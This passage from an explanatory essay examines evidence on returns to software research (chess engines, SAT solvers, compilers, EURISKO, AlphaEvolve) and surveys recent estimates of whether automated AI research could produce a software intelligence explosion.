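Overall, software gains were 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. Progress was mostly incremental and looked fairly smooth on a scale of years, which is some evidence against Bostrom's idea that a single missing insight could produce a leap. The main exception in chess was a large jump in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 appeared. Yudkowsky thought open-source engines had sped up progress, and the developer of Houdini, the top engine in 2013, credited them with much of its strength. But Grace found no general acceleration in the ratings.

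She warns that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved a lot. For example, João Marques-Silva collected SAT problems to illustrate how fast the field had moved, and the time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. The SAT competitions, whose organizers didn't choose problems to make progress look good, show the 5–15% improvement per year in the table. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* notes that her machine learning data stop in 2013 and that the field seemed to move faster afterwards. Factoring slowed down. The record went from 232 digits in 2009 to 250 in 2020, or less than two digits per year, and both results used the same method, the number field sieve.

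Grace couldn't estimate recalcitrance from most of this evidence, because she had little data on effort. Even when one person wrote a chess program, it was unclear how many hours the work took or how many of the ideas came from other people.

### Software written for bigger computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano divided progress into three parts rather than just software and hardware: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He added the third part because programmers write engines for the computers of their day, so some new software is better only in that it makes good use of a bigger machine. The distinction matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI software improves while the amount of hardware stays constant, because gains that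 depend on ever bigger computers would stop.

Christiano proposed two matches to separate software improvement from adaptation to new hardware, and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran them well. In the first, a new engine plays an old one on the old engine's hardware, and you reduce the new engine's computation until the two are even. In the second, both start on new hardware, and you increase the old engine's computation until it catches up. Suppose the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware's computation to draw even, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's computation. Software has then improved 100-fold for play on the old hardware, and the other factor of 100 comes from adaptation. He also wanted to exclude opening books and endgame tables produced by large computers, since they would make human research look more productive than it was.

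A forum member called Hippke had already tried something like the first match. In 2020 Hippke estimated that Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, could play at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997.

Before doing further experiments, Hippke guessed that software accounted for about 70% of the gain in Elo over the previous 25 years. Stockfish had gained some 700 points in eight years on constant hardware, and Hippke estimated that faster computers added 375 points over those years. Hippke said computing power had grown 400-fold in that time, but at 70 points per doubling, 375 points implies only about 40-fold growth. Another commenter warned that matches between versions of Stockfish exaggerate the gains.

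Hippke then ran an old engine on modern hardware. About 200 times the computation added only 274 points, or 36 per doubling. Returns to computation fall as an engine gets more of it. Hippke estimates that the first doublings on a very slow machine add 300 points each, doublings in the usual range about 70, and later ones 30. So even on the Elo scale, Felten's straight line overstated hardware's contribution. Software's share of the gain therefore also varies. Hippke attributed about half of the gain over ten years to computing, but only about 22% of the gain over 25 years.

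Yudkowsky had written that in chess, modern software on a ten-year-old computer is definitely better than ten-year-old software on a modern computer. By Hippke's numbers, the two are about even when the gap is ten years, and the modern software wins easily when the gap is 25 years.

Adaptation is easiest to see in engines that use neural networks. Hippke found that Leela, one such engine, gained slightly more from extra computation than traditional engines did, and lost more when it had less. A commenter who knew Go reported that KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while considering only one line of play per move, and that the old programs couldn't reach this level even on large clusters. But nobody could have trained such a network on the computers of 20 years earlier. The finished program needs little computation because its developers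 had already used a lot to train it.

Another commenter doubted that chess was typical. The commenter argued that fields with a long history and a consistent measure of performance have probably progressed slowly and steadily, whereas in other fields a single paper might cut the necessary computation by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano knew of very few such leaps on problems that anyone cared about at the time. He thought that if doubling the research doubled performance in several different fields, that would also be evidence about neural networks.

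### Estimating r for software

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made the most careful estimate of this kind. When Stockfish's developers adopt an improvement, they measure how many Elo points it adds. Separate measurements show how many points the engine gains from more computing time, so we can convert an Elo gain into an equivalent increase in computation. For example, if doubling the computation adds 70 points, a change that adds 10 points is equivalent to having $2^{1/7}$ times the computation, or about 10% more. This expresses the output in the units that matter for self-improvement and avoids the argument about whether Elo is the natural scale.

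The three measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes. They found that $r$ was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is well below the figure of about 5 for chips and slightly below 1, the threshold for accelerating growth, but a 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.1. Even if $r$ is exactly 0.83, progress would slow quite gently. With $\lambda = 1$, an AI that had improved itself a thousandfold on fixed hardware would still be improving at about a quarter of its original percentage rate.

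The estimate is sensitive to the conversion from Elo. If a doubling of computation were worth 17% fewer points than they assumed, the same improvements would count as more doublings and $r$ would be 1. Given how much the value of a doubling varies in Hippke's experiments, an error of this size seems quite possible.

The number of tests is also an odd measure of effort, because a project can run more tests by having either more ideas or more computers. If testing grew faster than the amount of human thinking, dividing by the growth in tests understates the returns to thinking. But if progress depends on running more tests, fixed hardware would limit it, and an estimate based on thinking alone would be too optimistic.

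Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho also estimated $r$ for computer vision, SAT solving, linear programming and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. All four medians were above 1, but none significantly so. For each field they had only one average growth rate for efficiency, which they compared with the number of people publishing relevant papers. They gave Stockfish more weight because one data point isn't enough to test whether the model fits. The growth equation also requires a measure of how many copies of a finished AI could run on the same computers, whereas the vision figure measures the computation needed for training and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a program needs.

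Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho also warn that hardware improved throughout these periods, at about the same rate as software. Better hardware may have let researchers try more complex algorithms, which is Christiano's third factor on a larger scale. If so, an $r$ estimated at above 1 for those years might fall below 1 once hardware stopped improving. They conclude that a software explosion is possible, but that the data aren't strong evidence for one.

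## Software that improves software, from compilers to AI research

The chess programs and SAT solvers did not help improve themselves, but compilers have long been able to. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also rearranges the code so that it runs faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, you can run it on its own source code.

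In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky explained why running an optimizing compiler on its own source code soon stops improving it. The first run produces a faster compiler. But an optimizing compiler is only allowed to change how quickly a program runs, not what it does, so the faster compiler applies the same optimizations as the old one. If you run it on the source code again, you get the same output.

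He then noticed a way around this. Suppose the compiler has so many possible optimizations to try that it always runs out of time. A faster version would get further and find more. Say the first round makes the compiler 20% faster. It now does 20% more searching in the same time, and if the gain is proportional to the searching, the second round produces a compiler that is 20% × 1.2 = 24% faster than the original. The third gives 20% × 1.24 = 24.8%. Continuing forever gives:

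$$0.2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^3 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.2} = 0.25$$

So the compiler never gets more than 25% faster. Each gain in speed produces a gain only a fifth as large in the next round, which makes Yudkowsky's $k$ equal to 0.2. Even that value is high, because a well-designed compiler would try the most promising optimizations first, so extra searching would find less. Yudkowsky himself called the proportionality unrealistic. If it did hold, a compiler would have to double its speed in the first round to keep gaining without limit.

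### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an AI program from the 1980s, could change how it worked, not just how fast it ran. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, including some for inventing and modifying heuristics, themselves included. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat said most of the conceptual work was finding a way to write the heuristics so that changing them would sometimes be useful instead of just breaking them.

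EURISKO designed circuits, as well as fleets for the war game Traveller, where it became champion without having practiced against a human. But its improvements led to fewer and fewer further improvements. Lenat helped by pruning bad heuristics, but eventually even he couldn't improve it further.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that EURISKO lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. It changed itself either blindly, as in mutation, or by following simple rules. Lenat thought it lacked knowledge of the world, and he then spent decades on Cyc, a huge database of common sense that people entered by hand. One reader found Lenat's theory plausible and complained that Yudkowsky hadn't explained what was wrong with it.

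One program isn't enough to show which of them was right. It is a counterexample to the idea that a system will take off as soon as it can rewrite its own rules, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that starts out as good at research as its builders.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers to argue against an intelligence explosion in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". A compiler can improve itself by compiling itself, but only once, and after that a programmer has to think of new optimizations. Chiang also argued that self-improvement happens in a civilization, where many people build on each other's work, rather than in a single mind.

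Yudkowsky and Chiang agree about compilers but disagree about whether an AI researcher would be like the compiler or like the programmer who keeps thinking of new optimizations. Chiang's point about civilization is weaker if there are many AIs. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as it does today, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

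### An AI that speeds up its own training

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that invents new optimizations. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automated tests score the results, and the best programs go into the prompts for the next round of proposals. The process is a kind of evolution, as EURISKO's partly was, but the mutations come from a model trained on a large amount of code.

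AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The total saving is small because the multiplication took up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so we can apply the compiler series to this saving. Training in 1% less time is about 1.01% faster. If all of that speedup went into better optimization, $k$ would be 0.0101 and the total gain, after infinitely many rounds, would be 1.02%. This estimate is too high, since AlphaEvolve doesn't search any faster because Gemini took less time to train.

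But unlike the compiler, AlphaEvolve can look for different improvements. About 69 separate 1% reductions in training time would double the speed of training. Google DeepMind reports several other improvements, including a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. More importantly for a feedback loop, optimizing a routine now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. We'd need to know how quickly such discoveries get harder to find, and we can't learn that from a list of successes. AlphaEvolve also works only on problems where a program can score the answers.

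Chan and colleagues think AI may take over more of the work than earlier tools did. Better chips have always helped engineers design chips, but people still did much of the work. If AI did nearly all AI research, each advance would speed up nearly all of the research behind the next one.

### Estimates of r for AI software

If AI did all the research on fixed hardware, progress would accelerate when $r$, the returns to research effort, is above 1. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives most weight to Epoch AI's estimate of $r$ for image recognition, which has a median of 1.4 and a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. In that field, the computation needed to train a system to a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

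Eth and Davidson also look at algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms improved by 28% per year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US grew by about 7% per year, which suggests an $r$ of 4. They warn that this figure is especially rough. Close to half of the classes barely improved, so a slightly different selection of algorithms could have given a much lower median.

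Training efficiency leaves out a lot of progress. Developers also improve models and give them new abilities through fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps). Allowing for these methods, Eth and Davidson put $r$ at about 1 to 4, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would no longer be growing. They estimate a 30% to 60% probability of a software intelligence explosion if hardware stays constant and nobody intervenes.

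A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), shows each adjustment separately:

| Adjustment | Resulting $r$ |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
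| No new algorithms that need bigger hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The final estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It is close to the starting point only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The first adjustment assumes that doubling training efficiency is as useful as two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so Forethought chose 2. The final estimate would be 1.0 with 1.7 doublings and 0.6 with one.

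The factor of 9/16 is also doubtful. It is Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time divided by OpenAI's estimate of 16 months for a fixed level of performance. OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, so part of the difference could come from faster progress after 2019.

An $r$ of 1.2 wouldn't produce much acceleration anyway. In Forethought's model, each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by

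$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)}$$

where $p$ is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when twice as many AIs work in parallel. With their median $p$ of 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. The model also lowers $r$ as software approaches its limits, so that progress eventually slows down. Most of the speed comes at the start, when full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Forethought concludes that there is about a 60% chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of fitting ten.

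For the same reason, an $r$ slightly below 1 could still allow dramatic progress. Eth and Davidson give an example in which $r$ is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. AI would then double about 30 times in the first year, compared with about six times per year when they wrote.

### Poor data and a stretched model

Other estimates of $r$ are also above 1. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If $r$ stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

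But the number of papers in a field is a poor measure of the research behind it. Language models depend on residual connections, a method for training very deep networks that came out of computer vision, and a count of papers about language leaves out the work that produced them. Counting the staff of AI companies leaves out academics. If academic research grew more slowly than the companies did, the resulting estimate of $r$ is too low.

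The growth equation may be wrong too. Economists designed it for research efforts that grow by a few percent per year, but automation could multiply the effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much work can happen at the same time, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, before any of their experiments had finished. It also measures AI labor only by quantity, although even an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would be of little use in a laboratory. These problems don't all favor the same side of the debate, but they mean that estimates of $r$ are not meaningful beyond the first digit.

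Experiments would provide better evidence than more historical data. For example, a company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover.

### Running out of experiments

A test of this kind would help because computation may limit research more than thinking does. Suppose research effort is

$$E = K^{2/3} L^{1/3}$$

where $K$ is the computation available for experiments and $L$ is research labor. The weights roughly match how AI companies divide their research spending between computers and people. If software improves twofold on fixed hardware, $L$ doubles and $K$ stays the same, so effort rises by only 26%. This divides $r$ by three. Ho and Whitfill's highest central value, 1.9, becomes about 0.6.

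Better algorithms can also reduce the computation that experiments need, as Eth and Davidson point out. If you could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computation. With plenty of AI labor, a lab could check every experiment for bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

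A lot therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Chan and colleagues say that if they do, the limited data available rule out a software intelligence explosion, but that we don't know whether they do.

This creates a problem for Forethought's estimate, which falls only from 4 to 3 when computation for experiments stops growing. Forethought keeps the reduction small partly because the most important experiments use about as much computation as training a leading model. It reasons that companies have never been able to keep increasing the number of such experiments, so losing the growth in computation shouldn't matter much. But if the computation needed for important experiments grows with that used to train leading models, this is the case where the data count against an explosion.

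Training takes time as well, often several months for a leading model. If the first run takes two months and each run is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many runs would take a total of 20 months, or eight months if each is 25% shorter. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, although a lab would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten runs instead of improving models.

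### Two conditions instead of one

The calculations so far assume that AI does all of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers what happens while people still do part of it. An AI can improve in efficiency, which is how much research it does per unit of computation on the tasks it can handle, or in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can handle.

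Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the AI's tasks become almost free, but everything has to wait for the tasks that people still do. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the total supply of AI labor doesn't grow. An explosion requires both of these returns to be above 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

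Here $g_\nu$ is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, and $g_\alpha$ is how fast the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. The parameter $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and is zero if research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a rate of 0.92 per year and research effort at 0.86, so $r_E$ is 1.07. The estimate for capability uses tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that was still out of reach. After attributing 46% of the growth to software and the rest to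 computation, Tadepalli gets an $r_C$ of 3.45.

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations, a figure that Tadepalli says we shouldn't read as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about how fast it grows mattered more than all the other inputs combined. The result for capability depends on 96 test tasks being representative of AI research. The model also leaves out the computation needed for experiments and training, which could stop an explosion even when both returns are above 1.

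### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much AI has to help with AI research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability on an index made by Epoch AI. They calculate that each additional point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and that the increase has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become 4 times as productive at the required rate, but 2.4 times at the estimated rate. This estimate of returns is rough because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. They also think the 9% figure has been rising.

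Most company statistics measure how much work AI does, not how much faster it makes research. For example, Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

To calculate the returns from a measured speed-up, you'd also have to know how much the labor grew. A doubling of speed would imply much higher returns if AI had doubled the effective workforce than if it had multiplied it by 100. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Those ratings could show which work AI is taking over, but they don't measure what the work achieves either.

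Google's staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, according to a company statement quoted by Chan and colleagues. Yet FutureSearch notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google DeepMind's models, lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. So AI can take part in nearly all of a company's coding without reaching those thresholds. But a threshold is only reported as reached or not reached, so we can't use it to measure the returns.

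Tests of what AI can do without help have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, but that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. According to the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but can't yet handle open-ended ones. Tests like these measure what AI effort produces on particular problems, but finding a value for $r$ would require repeating a test with different amounts of effort and seeing how the gains change.
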